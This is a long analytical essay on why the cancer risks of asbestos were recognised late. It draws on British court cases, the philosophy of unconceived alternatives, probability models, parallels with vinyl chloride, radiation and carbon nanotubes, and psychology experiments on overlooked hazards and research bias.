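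The Court of Appeal took a narrower view in 2024. Thomas White had worked in a Liverpool hospital laboratory between 1949 and 1960, where asbestos mats under the Bunsen burners shed a little dust. The trial judge put his exposure at no more than 12 minutes a day and accepted an illustrative total dose of 0.2 to 0.4 fibre-years. The higher figure is about a 280th of the dose used to set the 1969 limit. The judge found that this exposure had materially increased White's risk of mesothelioma, but that the hospital could not have foreseen any injury.

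Lord Justice Stuart-Smith (2024), in *White v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*, upheld that decision. He reasoned that before the 1960s people knew only of asbestosis and, later, lung cancer. They thought both required substantial exposure, and since 1930 they had believed that work was safe below a "dust datum". A risk from lower exposure was not foreseeable merely because nobody had ruled it out. The court also rejected a claim on behalf of Derek Cuthbert, who had occasionally swept up near carpenters cutting asbestos board in the late 1950s.

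Hale treated the lack of a known safe level of asbestos dust as a reason for caution, whereas Stuart-Smith thought an employer needed some positive reason to suspect harm. He still accepted the result in *Jeromson*, because the engineers had breathed enough dust to risk asbestosis. So for work before the 1960s, how much dust an employer had to worry about depends largely on which diseases were already known.

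The 2024 judgment gives some support to the claim that progress against asbestosis created false confidence. The court found a widespread belief that exposure could be safe, and that belief began with research on asbestosis. But the judges read only documents that the parties had chosen. White's executors served no report from an expert on workplace dust, and the only such evidence at his trial came from the defence.

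Household exposure raises the same problem more sharply. In *Maguire v Harland and Wolff* (2005), a shipyard worker's wife had breathed dust from his clothes between 1961 and 1965. The company admitted negligence towards her husband, but the Court of Appeal rejected her claim by two to one. The majority found no evidence that anyone, inside or outside the industry, had recognised the danger to families by then.

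Claims about later exposure depend on how quickly employers should have learned of the research published in 1965. *Bussey v 00654701 Ltd* (2018) concerned a man who worked for a heating company in the late 1960s. The Court of Appeal allowed his widow's appeal, holding that the exposure levels in an official guidance note of 1970 were not a universal test of what an employer should have foreseen.

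A claim can also fail because the dose was too small to prove causation. Crown Office Chambers' *David Platt KC and John Williams successful in Court of Appeal* (2025) reports such a decision in a case brought for the estate of Elaine Johnstone against a garage in Newbury. According to the Law Gazette, her side argued that any increase over the background risk that was more than trivial should be enough, however small the absolute risk, but the judges disagreed.

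### Before and after 1960

Together, the rival explanations account for much of the delay, but different ones matter before and after the discovery of 1960.

| Explanation | Before 1960 | After 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Latency and rarity | Much of the delay in noticing mesothelioma | The long wait to learn how many people would die |
| Concealment | Slower acceptance of lung cancer; a few years' delay in reporting two mesotheliomas | Obstruction of mesothelioma research in South Africa |
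| Weak enforcement and narrow rules | Heavy exposure of laggers and some factory workers | Continued heavy exposure, especially outside factories |
| Cost | Dusty mines with few records of their workers | Continued mining and use of a known carcinogen |
| Masking | The belief that exposure too light to cause asbestosis was safe | A dust limit in 1969 calculated from asbestosis |

After 1960, masking explains little except the form of the dust limit. Governments and companies knew about mesothelioma and kept using asbestos mostly for economic reasons.

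Concealment, weak enforcement and cost do not fully explain the confidence of people who had nothing to hide before 1960. In 1931 Merewether and his colleague Middleton investigated workers who packed and stored finished asbestos goods. They found considerable dust around loose insulation and warned against complacency about it, but they called the dust from brake linings "trifling" and the risk "negligible". They were considering only the risk of asbestosis, and about that they may well have been right. They had no commercial reason to play down any other danger.

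Asbestosis could also make officials more alert to unknown harms. Section 47 of the Factories Act 1937 required employers to protect workers from any "substantial quantity of dust of any kind", even without proof that it was harmful. In his report for 1938, the Chief Inspector praised this provision and warned that research might show apparently harmless dusts to be dangerous. His example was asbestos, which people had thought harmless not many years before. But the law did not define "substantial", and Stuart-Smith found nothing in the literature before the 1960s to suggest that anyone feared injury from much less asbestos than it took to cause asbestosis.

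## What a known harm should lead us to expect about unknown ones

In his 1938 warning, the Chief Inspector of Factories reasoned from asbestos to other dusts. He could have reasoned the same way from asbestosis to other diseases caused by asbestos, without having a particular one in mind.

The European Environment Agency suggests that once someone has found one harmful property of a chemical, it may be prudent to consider that the chemical has less obvious harms too. In six of the agency's case studies, easily identified short-term effects came before chronic ones, sometimes by many decades. The six were sulphur dioxide, ionising radiation, benzene, asbestos, tributyltin (an ingredient of ships' paint) and PCBs (a group of persistent industrial chemicals). Asbestos fits this pattern only loosely, since asbestosis is itself chronic.

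The editors warn that this is not a general rule. Chlorofluorocarbons were less hazardous in ordinary ways than the chemicals they replaced, so no early poisonings hinted at the damage to the ozone layer. So although a first harm is a reason to look for others, we should keep looking even when none has been found.

The six cases also cannot show how often a second harm follows a first, because the agency chose them to illustrate warnings that people had acted on too late. Estimating the frequency would require a list of all substances with a known short-term effect, including those for which nothing worse was found. Ammonia, for example, burns the eyes and lungs, but nobody has established that it causes cancer.

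### Ruling out only the harms one has thought of

"Asbestosis is controlled, so asbestos is safe" is an eliminative inference. *The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Konstantinou, 2022) defines this as drawing a conclusion by excluding all competing alternatives. An inspector lists the ways asbestos might hurt people, finds that none occurs at the present dust level, and concludes that the level is safe. The inference works only if the list contains every serious possibility.

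The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists often lack such a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out his argument from the history of science. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to today's. At each stage the available evidence also supported the later theories, but nobody had thought of them yet. Since this has happened repeatedly, Stanford infers that good alternatives to many present theories probably exist too. These alternatives only have to fit what people have observed so far, not all possible evidence.

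Asbestos met that condition in 1931. The hypothesis that asbestos harms people only by scarring their lungs was familiar, but nobody had thought that it might also cause a tumour some forty years after first exposure. Hardly anyone in the factories Merewether studied had worked there long enough to develop such a tumour, so both hypotheses predicted almost exactly what he found, and his evidence supported them about equally well.

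One reply to Stanford, from Philip Kitcher, is "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Lord Justice Stuart-Smith held employers to much the same standard in the 2024 laboratory case. This is sensible as a rule about belief, since a scientist who gave up every theory that might have an unknown rival would have none left. It is less suited to setting a dust limit, because someone has to choose the limit now, and people will breathe the dust whether or not anyone has proposed a rival hypothesis.

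Another reply is that the well-supported parts of old theories tend to survive, and that we need only believe those parts. Merewether's findings that asbestos scars the lungs and that longer exposure is worse have both survived. The discovery of mesothelioma overturned only his unstated assumption that the dust did nothing else, for which he had hardly any evidence. This reply weakens Stanford's case against believing scientific theories, but the inspector was still wrong to make that assumption.

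*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* also objects that it is unclear where the argument applies. Stanford concedes that elimination usually works in everyday life, where we know most of the options. A mechanic can safely work through a list of reasons an engine has stalled. Perhaps elimination also works for dust diseases with short delays between exposure and illness, because doctors had seen many of them. But doctors could not have learned from those diseases to expect one that took forty years to appear.

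### Giving the unforeseen a probability

Someone who suspects the list is incomplete can add an entry for "some other serious disease" and give it a probability. Philosophers call this a *catch-all*. An invented example shows how one known harm should affect its probability. Suppose a fifth of industrial dusts are biologically active and the rest are nearly inert. Suppose also that, within each group, whether a dust causes scarring is independent of whether it causes another disease.

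| | Active dust | Nearly inert dust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all dusts | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that it scars the lungs | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that it causes some other serious disease | 40% | 2% |

Suppose a fifth of dusts are active, and 40 per cent of active dusts cause a serious disease other than lung scarring, compared with 2 per cent of inactive ones. Before anyone knows of a harm, the chance that a given dust causes such a disease is 9.6 per cent. Then doctors discover that it scars the lungs. Active dusts do this far more often than inactive ones, so the chance that this dust is active rises from 20 to 71 per cent, and the chance that it causes another serious disease triples to 29 per cent.

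Now the factory reduces the dust until the scarring stops. If the other disease could also occur at the lower dust level, its probability remains 29 per cent. Fewer people may develop it, but the end of scarring is not evidence against its existence. A reasoner might instead give even odds that the other disease arises only in scarred lungs, as many doctors believed of lung cancer. Controlling the scarring would then cut the probability to about 15 per cent, still 1.5 times what it was before the first discovery. To be less worried about other diseases than at the start, the reasoner would have to be more than two-thirds sure that they depended on scarring.

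Discovering one harm can also reasonably reduce suspicion of others. Before 1930, unexplained illness among asbestos workers was evidence that the dust was harmful. Once asbestosis explained those illnesses, they were no longer evidence of a further disease. This reasoning is sound for cases that fit the known disease, but not for a patient like Owen's ship's steward, whose brief exposure, long delay and unusual tumour all needed another explanation.

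Some philosophers doubt that a catch-all such as "anything else" makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that to understand it, a person would seem to need the complete set of possibilities, from which to subtract the known ones. de Canson defends catch-alls in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and holds that becoming aware of something new means learning to draw finer distinctions. The dispute matters less for asbestos than for physics, because a doctor could recognise an instance of "another fatal disease caused by this dust", even though the description is vague.

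It is harder to say how the other probabilities should change when someone names the missing possibility. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. If tuberculosis seemed nine times as likely as secondary cancer to a doctor who had not heard of mesothelioma, it should still seem nine times as likely once the doctor has. Steele and Stefánsson reply that a new idea can be evidence about old ones. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house and concludes that they are having an affair. When someone suggests that they may be planning his birthday party, an affair becomes less likely relative to a warm friendship, although he had already considered both.

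Asbestos is a similar counterexample. An inspector in 1931 might have thought light exposure to asbestos was a hundred times more likely to be harmless than harmful. After learning that a few months' exposure could cause a tumour, he should have revised those odds.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) presents a later model that gives "none of the above" its own probability. With two courses of action and two known outcomes, there are four ways things could turn out. Adding "none of the above" as a third outcome makes nine, five of them only partly described. If someone discovers a new outcome, the total rises to 16, seven of them partly described. The combined probability of the partly described ones can still fall, as when explorers charted a new region and left less of the Earth to discover. It can also rise, as when the discovery of DNA's structure raised more questions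 than it answered, or stay the same.

The model does not determine which of these comparisons suits asbestos. By 1960, doctors could have seen mesothelioma as completing the list of diseases caused by asbestos or as a sign that the list was longer than they had thought. The list was longer, and in 2009 the International Agency for Research on Cancer added cancers of the larynx and ovary.

### Estimating what has not yet appeared

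Statisticians can estimate the chance of meeting something new without guessing what it is. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 500 butterflies and finds that 15 species appear only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught is 15 divided by 500, or 3 per cent.

Of the 500 butterflies, 15 were the only ones of their species in the catch. Each of them would have been a new species if the naturalist had caught it last. Many one-off sightings therefore suggest that much remains unseen.

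The method assumes that every catch is a random draw from the same population, but latency breaks this assumption. Suppose a factory's dust will eventually kill 1,000 people, 700 from asbestosis within thirty years and 300 from mesothelioma after forty. The first 200 deaths are all from asbestosis, so no disease has appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero, yet mesothelioma will cause 300 of the remaining 800 deaths. The error grows with more data. After 700 deaths the estimate is still zero, but mesothelioma will cause all 300 of the remaining deaths.

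The observer must also be able to tell the kinds apart, which Merewether's combined count of lung and pleural cancers did not allow.

### Vinyl chloride and radiation

Research into one harm from vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, led to the discovery of another. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, describes warnings in the 1950s and 1960s of damage to workers' skin and bones and to the livers of laboratory animals. Companies at first hid these findings from other workers and from regulators. In some workers the bone at the fingertips dissolved, and around 1970 the Italian physician Pierluigi Viola exposed rats to the gas to reproduce this condition. He found tumours instead.

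Cesare Maltoni's long-term animal experiments in Bologna then produced angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. In January 1974 the American company B. F. Goodrich announced that several of its workers had died of the same cancer. By 1975 the United States had cut its exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 1. Investigators took only about four years to get from finding the first tumours in rats to finding the deaths in people, partly because they knew where to look.

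After discovering that vinyl chloride causes angiosarcoma, researchers did not quickly find the next harm. The International Agency for Research on Cancer did not accept until 2007 that vinyl chloride also causes hepatocellular carcinoma, the common form of liver cancer, and it relied mainly on evidence from the early 2000s. The delay may have occurred because extra cases of a common cancer do not stand out, which also made lung cancer hard to attribute to asbestos.

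Radiation, like asbestos, had a limit based on the first harm it was known to cause. X-rays burned experimenters' skin within months of their discovery in 1895. In 1925 Arthur Mutscheller proposed that workers should receive no more than a hundredth of a skin-reddening dose in a month, and in 1934 an international committee adopted a comparable limit of 0.2 roentgens a day. Unlike the British asbestos limit, this had a large safety margin, but a margin set against burns was not enough to protect people from cancer. The limit allowed about 50 roentgens in a working year, very roughly 25 times the present recommended average.

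Investigators did much better with the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki than with asbestos workers. They enrolled about 120,000 people, including some who had been away from the cities when the bombs fell in 1945, and followed them for life. Extra leukaemias appeared within a few years of the bombings and then declined, while other cancers increased later. If the investigators had stopped once the leukaemias declined, they would have missed most of the extra cancers.

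### Carbon nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes are extremely thin cylinders of carbon, and some are as long and stiff as asbestos fibres. A 1998 article in *Science* raised the question of whether they were "the next asbestos". Industry was then making very little of the material, so toxicologists could test the idea before many people had breathed it in.

In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues injected mice with 50 micrograms of nanotubes in the abdominal cavity, where asbestos is known to cause mesothelioma. Two of the nanotube samples contained long, straight fibres, and two contained short or tangled ones. Other mice received the same dose of long or short amosite asbestos fibres or carbon particles, or only the carrier liquid. Within a week the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and small nodules of scar-like tissue, much as long amosite did. The short and tangled nanotubes had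 little effect. The pilot experiment used few animals and was too brief to show whether tumours would follow.

The same year, Atsuya Takagi and colleagues looked for tumours. They gave mice 3 milligrams of nanotubes, sixty times as much, and used a strain with only one working copy of a gene that suppresses tumours. Within about six months, 14 of 16 mice given nanotubes had mesothelioma, compared with 14 of 18 given crocidolite. Critics objected to the size of the dose. In 2012 the group reported a year-long test with smaller doses, in which 3 micrograms caused mesothelioma in 5 of 20 mice, 30 micrograms in 17 and 300 micrograms in 19.

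These experiments are strong evidence that some nanotubes can cause the tumour once they reach the lining of the abdomen, but weaker evidence about the risk to workers, because injection bypasses the lungs and the mice were unusually prone to cancer. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed the nanotube that Takagi used as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and judged the evidence on other types insufficient to classify them.

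Knowledge of the harm from asbestos sped up the search for harm from nanotubes, but the toxicologists were looking for a kind of harm they had already conceived of. They chose to study long fibres, the abdominal lining and mesothelioma because of asbestos. If nanotubes can injure people in a way that asbestos does not, these tests would probably have missed it. NIOSH also relied on familiar harms when it recommended an American exposure limit in 2013. It derived its risk estimates from inflammation and scarring in rodents' lungs, and set the limit at 1 microgram per cubic metre, about the lowest level its method could measure reliably.

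Researchers are usually slow to move on from known hazards to new ones. In the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*, Philippe Grandjean counted articles in environmental and toxicology journals on seven substances from the agency's earlier report. He found 14,816 articles published since 1899 with one of the substances in the title. Of these, 5,876 appeared between 2000 and 2009, when the dangers were already well known. Some of this reflects the growth of scientific publishing. Still, an American review in the 1980s found that 78 per cent of the most heavily produced industrial chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity data, and later checks found little improvement.

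The dust example implies that a substance with one known harm is more likely to have another, so further work on it is worthwhile unless that work merely confirms the first harm again. Grandjean's counts cannot separate work that looks for new harms from work that reconfirms known ones.

### Precautions against a harm nobody can name

Some precautions do not depend on knowing which disease a substance causes. The agency's editors suggest screening out substances that persist or build up in living things, so that any harm discovered later is smaller. Asbestos in a building would fail such a test, because it stays there for decades after people learn of the danger. Persistence in the body is a less reliable guide, and a test for that alone might have passed chrysotile, which leaves the lungs fairly quickly.

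Limiting the number of people exposed to a substance also limits the damage from any disease it is not yet known to cause. To do that for asbestos, officials would have needed to know how many people breathed it, a count Merewether and Price had not thought worth making.

Long-term records are cheap by comparison. A register of everyone who had worked with asbestos, linked to death certificates, would have been useful whatever they died of. With it, the tumours could have been recognised sooner, though not soon enough to save the first generation, whose exposure was over before the tumours appeared.

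Grandjean also gives a reason to leave a margin. He observes that nearly all exposure limits for hazardous agents have fallen over time, as researchers found harm at lower levels than they had expected. If revisions almost always lower the limit, a regulator can anticipate some of them by starting lower. Part of the trend may come from a declining tolerance of risk, so it does not show exactly how much lower to start.

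The usual objection is that such precautions have no clear limit, because any material might have an unconceived harm, and so might its replacement. Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, answer with a model in which a decision-maker can approve a project, reject it, or pay for a study first.

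The numbers in this example are invented. The project is worth £10 million and has a one in five chance of causing damage. In three cases out of four, the hazard is an ordinary one and the damage would cost £10 million. In the fourth, the decision-maker has not thought of the hazard, and the damage would cost £200 million. A £2 million study would reveal which hazard the project carries, but not whether the damage will occur.

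| Rule | What the decision-maker does | True average result |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only known hazards | Approves without a study | Loss of £1.5 million |
| Avoid every possible bad surprise | Rejects without a study | Zero |
| Accept possible surprises if there is a fallback | Studies, then rejects only if the large hazard appears | Gain of £4 million |

Someone who believes the list of hazards is complete would see the study as a waste of £2 million, because no expected result would change the decision. The strictest rule forbids the study too, since it might cost money and end in rejection. Grant and Quiggin consider this excessive and would allow a risky choice if the decision-maker can back out of it with limited losses, which gives precaution a stopping point.

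Their answer depends on two conditions that asbestos met only in part. The first is that there is a safe alternative, but giving up asbestos meant either more danger from fire or substitutes whose effects were also unknown. The second is that the study can find the hazard in time. No survey of living workers in the 1930s could have found the mesothelioma risk in time, and giving up asbestos became more expensive with every building that contained it.

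Another reply to Sunstein is that ignorance is greater in some situations than in others. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, point out that people apparently learn to recognise when they are more likely to have overlooked something. In 1931 asbestos was known to cause one serious disease, it had been in heavy use for only a short time, and almost no workers had been followed into old age. Few materials had all of these features. Familiarity is an imperfect guide, though, since people had worked with wood for thousands of years before doctors linked its dust to nasal cancer.

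These replies help decide which materials deserve extra caution, but they don't give a dust limit. Nobody in 1931 could have calculated a limit of 0.1 fibres per millilitre from a disease that had not yet been named. Officials could have given shipyard laggers a right to respirators, kept dust well below the level found in spinning, and kept a register of everyone exposed. The risk of asbestosis alone would have justified the respirators and the lower dust level, so officials would have needed to invoke unknown diseases only to justify the cost of the register.

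## Whether attention to one danger weakens the search for others

Nobody can test whether doctors in the 1930s would have noticed mesothelioma sooner if asbestosis had not existed, but psychologists can make the same kind of comparison on a much smaller scale. They give one group of people a shorter list of problems than another, or add an obvious abnormality to some X-rays and not others, and compare what people overlook in each case.

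### Fault trees with branches removed

A *fault tree* is a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail. Engineers use it to estimate how likely a failure is, so a missing branch can make the estimate too low. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 about a car that will not start. Their full tree had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The six were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Students looked at the diagram and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

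The researchers showed the full tree to 93 students. Another 55 saw one of two pruned versions, each missing three of the six main branches. In the instructions, the researchers told all the students that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system for 19.5 per cent of failures, the ignition for 14.4, mischief for 5.1 and other problems for 7.8, a total of 46.8 per cent. Students whose tree lacked the first three branches should therefore have put about that much under "other". They put 14 per cent there and gave most of the remainder to the battery and the fuel system.

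The last column of the table shows how much of the missing branches' share people moved to "other".

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | "Other" if fully adjusted | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
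| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share, compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same tree. The groups were small, though, and only 13 mechanics saw the full version. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust completely.

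A second experiment by the same team repeated the result and produced another that is more relevant to asbestos. Seeing a pruned tree, with its shorter list of causes, also lowered people's estimate of the chance that the car would fail to start for any reason.

Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

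- People may not think of causes that the diagram leaves out.
- They may think of a missing cause but file it under a branch that is still there, such as a faulty starter under "battery".
- They may trust whoever drew the diagram to have left out only minor things.

They concluded that the first was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguous categories added to the problem. The distinction matters because someone who puts a cause in the wrong category has not overlooked it.

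Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose a simpler mechanism. They think people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. Someone with seven categories starts near 14 per cent for each, and someone with four starts near 25 per cent. Cutting the list from seven categories to four should therefore raise "Other" by about three-quarters. It rose by about that much in the first group of students in the table, who may not have noticed the missing branches. It nearly tripled in the second group, so some of those students probably did notice that the battery branch was missing. Fox and Clemen found that this bias shrinks with knowledge of the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis show it.

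The fault-tree experiments differ from the asbestos case in two ways. First, the missing branches were familiar. Students and mechanics know that cars have ignition systems and could have thought of them with a little effort, but no such effort would have led an inspector in 1931 to think of mesothelioma. The experiments are better evidence about harms that are known but left out, as mesothelioma was when Britain set its dust limit in 1969. Second, everyone in the experiments saw a list of some kind, so the results can't show whether a short list is worse than none.

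Spelling out the alternatives seems to help, although people can spell out only the ones they can imagine. In a related experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches for lost people estimated where a missing person might be. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who first considered the possibilities inside.

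### Missed second abnormalities

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that they were more likely to miss an abnormality in an image if they had already found another. They called this *satisfaction of search*, on the theory that the first finding satisfied the radiologist, who then stopped looking. Many psychologists now prefer the term *subsequent search misses*, which doesn't imply a cause.

To measure the effect, researchers take chest X-rays that already contain an abnormality and add an artificial nodule, a small round spot that is easier to see, to half of them. Radiologists then read both sets. Kevin Berbaum and his colleagues found that radiologists missed the original abnormality more often when the nodule was present. Image quality cannot explain the difference, because the abnormality looks the same in both sets.

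The size of the effect is harder to state. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, cite an estimate that the effect accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. This share does not show how much a first finding raises the chance of missing a second.

The answer also depends on how often people find a target when it appears alone. Suppose they find both targets in 55 per cent of images that contain two. If they find the harder one 60 per cent of the time when it appears alone, the first target has reduced their success only slightly, but if they find it 80 per cent of the time, the reduction is large. In *Great expectations*, two groups given slightly different instructions found both targets in 56 and 53 per cent of images, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the size of the effect differed significantly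 between the groups when the researchers compared these scores with each group's success at finding single targets.

The original explanation, early stopping, fell out of favour because radiologists in Berbaum's study spent as long on X-rays with the added nodule as on those without it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats the idea as refuted. But equal total time is weak evidence against it, since a reader who spends time on the nodule has less for the rest of the image. In a later study of CT scans, which show the body as a stack of thin slices, readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained the nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, so total time hardly changed.

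Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid semi-transparent faces, some easy to spot and some well camouflaged, in photographs of forests. Each photograph had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both, and each participant saw only one version. Participants had 30 minutes for 60 scenes, to mimic the time pressure on working radiologists. To separate searching from reporting, the researchers counted only the time spent looking, not the time spent answering questions about a face already found.

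Sixty members of the public and a smaller group of radiologists both missed more of the hard faces when an easy one was present. People who stopped looking sooner after finding the easy face showed the largest increase in misses. This is a correlation, so hasty people might be worse at both parts of the task. Adamo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that controlled for differences in general attentiveness and still found the link.

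A first finding makes a second harder to see on average, but many people still see it. In the pilot for the forest experiment, the average drop in detection was slightly less than half the standard deviation of the drop across participants. If the drops followed a bell curve, about a third of participants would have shown no drop.

Two other explanations have good support. One is that finding a target prepares people to see more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage check with nearly a hundred kinds of forbidden object, people missed fewer second objects when these were identical to the first than when they differed in colour or category. But they still missed some identical ones, so similarity cannot explain every miss.

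The other explanation is that the first target uses up attention and memory. People made fewer errors when the first target disappeared from the screen after they found it. They were also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it within about half a second of the first. Adamo and colleagues conclude that none of the three theories explains everything, and propose their own, based on the mental template that a searcher compares with the image. Early stopping plays little part in their theory, so the results of the forest experiment are hard to reconcile with it.

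Some of these explanations fit asbestos better than others. A half-second lapse in attention cannot explain why a profession overlooked a tumour for decades, since doctors had many chances to look again. Early stopping and a preference for similar cases are more plausible over such a long period. A doctor who wants to know why an asbestos worker died may stop at asbestosis because it answers the question. A doctor who has learned to recognise asbestosis may also look for illnesses like it, in workers with long exposure and scarred lungs.

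### The gorilla in the scan

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the best-known demonstration of a different failure, which Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published in 2013. Twenty-four experienced radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules. Each scan contained about ten. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five slices. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it. They had spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

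This is *inattentional blindness*, in which people busy with one task fail to notice something conspicuous that they did not expect. It differs from missing a second abnormality because the radiologists were not looking for gorillas. *How did I miss that?* points out that the second target in a satisfaction-of-search study is usually something the reader is trying to find, such as another fracture. The assigned task seems to have made the radiologists miss the gorilla, whether or not they had already found a nodule. The gorilla was also dark, while the nodules were bright.

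A radiologist who misses a gorilla in a scan has not necessarily read it badly, since real scans never contain one. A fairer test uses an unexpected object that matters medically. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on the subject in radiology, and in some of them the object was a real medical finding such as a large breast mass. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists also train to look for *incidental findings*, abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, and may have specific search strategies for them. Such a strategy protects against missing an unexpected abnormality only if someone has already thought to include it.

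The gorilla resembles mesothelioma more closely than a second nodule does, because nobody had told the observers to look for either one. But mesothelioma was harder to recognize. Anyone who noticed the gorilla would have known at once what it was, whereas many pathologists who saw a mesothelioma thought it was a cancer that had spread from another organ.

### Feeling safer after doing something

Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies decisions about climate change, proposed that acting on a danger can also make people less concerned about it. In the late 1980s, she and a group of agricultural economists surveyed farmers in Illinois. Some preferred a government policy on climate change, others said they would change their production methods, and others saw ways to adapt financially. None considered that they might need several responses over a long period. Weber later called this *single-action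 bias*. On her account, people act to relieve anxiety, and once it has gone they have less reason to do anything else.

The survey is weak evidence for that explanation. A farmer who names one response may have money for only one, may think one is enough, or may be giving the interviewer a short answer. To test the idea, researchers would have to assign some people at random to take one precaution and then see whether they were less willing than the others to take another.

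Experiments on environmental habits come fairly close to this design. A first action sometimes makes people less willing to take another and sometimes more willing, perhaps because they begin to see themselves as people who do such things. But many of these experiments concern habits such as recycling, where there is little fear to relieve, so they do not test Weber's mechanism very well.

Flood defences provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Slovic and colleagues cite 1978 research finding that dams and levees gave people a false sense of security and encouraged them to build on the flood plain. Floods became rarer, but each one did so much more damage that the average yearly loss was higher than before the dams existed. The higher loss alone does not show that people misjudged the risk, because it can be reasonable to build on land that now floods less often, and the new buildings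 have value too. Stronger evidence comes from the geographer Robert Kates, who observed in 1962 that people on flood plains treated the floods they had recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about.

The Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976, is closer to the asbestos case. A congressional committee blamed the unwarranted confidence of engineers who were certain they had solved the many serious problems that arose during construction. At the time, about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers did not usually calculate a probability of failure. Such an example calls for caution, because no committee investigated engineers who were just as confident about dams that held.

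A person can show any one of these effects without the others, though the three are easy to confuse. The right-hand column gives an example of how each might have appeared in the history of asbestos.

| Effect | Main evidence | Possible example with asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a second problem that is in view | Experiments with added nodules and hidden faces | A pathologist counts a pleural tumour as a lung cancer |
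| Giving too little probability to "anything else" | Fault-tree experiments | A committee sets a dust limit as if only the listed disease mattered |
| Feeling safer about the whole hazard after acting on part of it | Farmers' answers, flood losses, one dam | An official takes the decline of asbestosis as a sign that asbestos is safe |

Missing a second problem, underrating unknown dangers and feeling safer after acting can occur separately. A doctor may miss a tumour and still believe that asbestos has undiscovered dangers, and a committee may underrate those dangers even if it has taken no action that could reassure it. The evidence is strongest for missed second problems, where researchers have repeated the basic result many times with both experts and novices. It is weakest for feeling safer after acting, which is a problem for the masking claim because the idea that managing asbestosis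 created false confidence depends mainly on that effect.

### Which chemicals scientists study

Scientific fields can also concentrate on familiar dangers. In a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Philippe Grandjean counted articles on seven well-known hazards. Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011) made a much broader count in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*. In 78 journals in environmental science, public health and toxicology, they found 119,636 articles from 2000 to 2009 that a chemical database had linked to at least one substance. Because some articles were linked to several substances, there were 760,056 links in all.

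Twenty environmental chemicals accounted for 12 per cent of the links. The ten most studied were all metals or similar elements, led by copper, with 9,573 links, and lead, which people have known to be toxic since antiquity. The order of the top twenty barely changed over the decade.

The researchers then compared two groups at opposite extremes. The first contained six substances from the European Environment Agency's case studies, including benzene and PCBs, whose dangers scientists had already studied thoroughly. The second had 13 chemicals that American industry produced in large amounts and that the US Environmental Protection Agency had listed in 2006 as most in need of data.

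| | Six well-studied substances | 13 priority chemicals with little data |
|---|---|---|
| Links, 2000–2009 | 8,267 | 352 |
| Average per substance | 1,378 | 27 |
| Most studied substance | PCBs, 3,897 | 1,3-dichlorobenzene, 242 |
| Substances with no links | 0 | 4 |

The average well-studied substance had about fifty times as many links as the average priority chemical. The agency's request for data seems to have made little difference, since the priority chemicals had 36 links per year before the list and 39 per year just after it. One exception was triclocarban, an antibacterial ingredient, which went from eight links in seven years to 35 in the next four.

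Grandjean and colleagues attribute the pattern to a *Matthew effect*. The sociologist Robert Merton took the term from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have, and used it to describe how scientists get more credit when they are already famous. In this case, a chemical attracts research because it has already been studied. Laboratories own the instruments for measuring metals, supervisors pass on the methods they know, and funding agencies can easily find experts who will recommend another study of lead.

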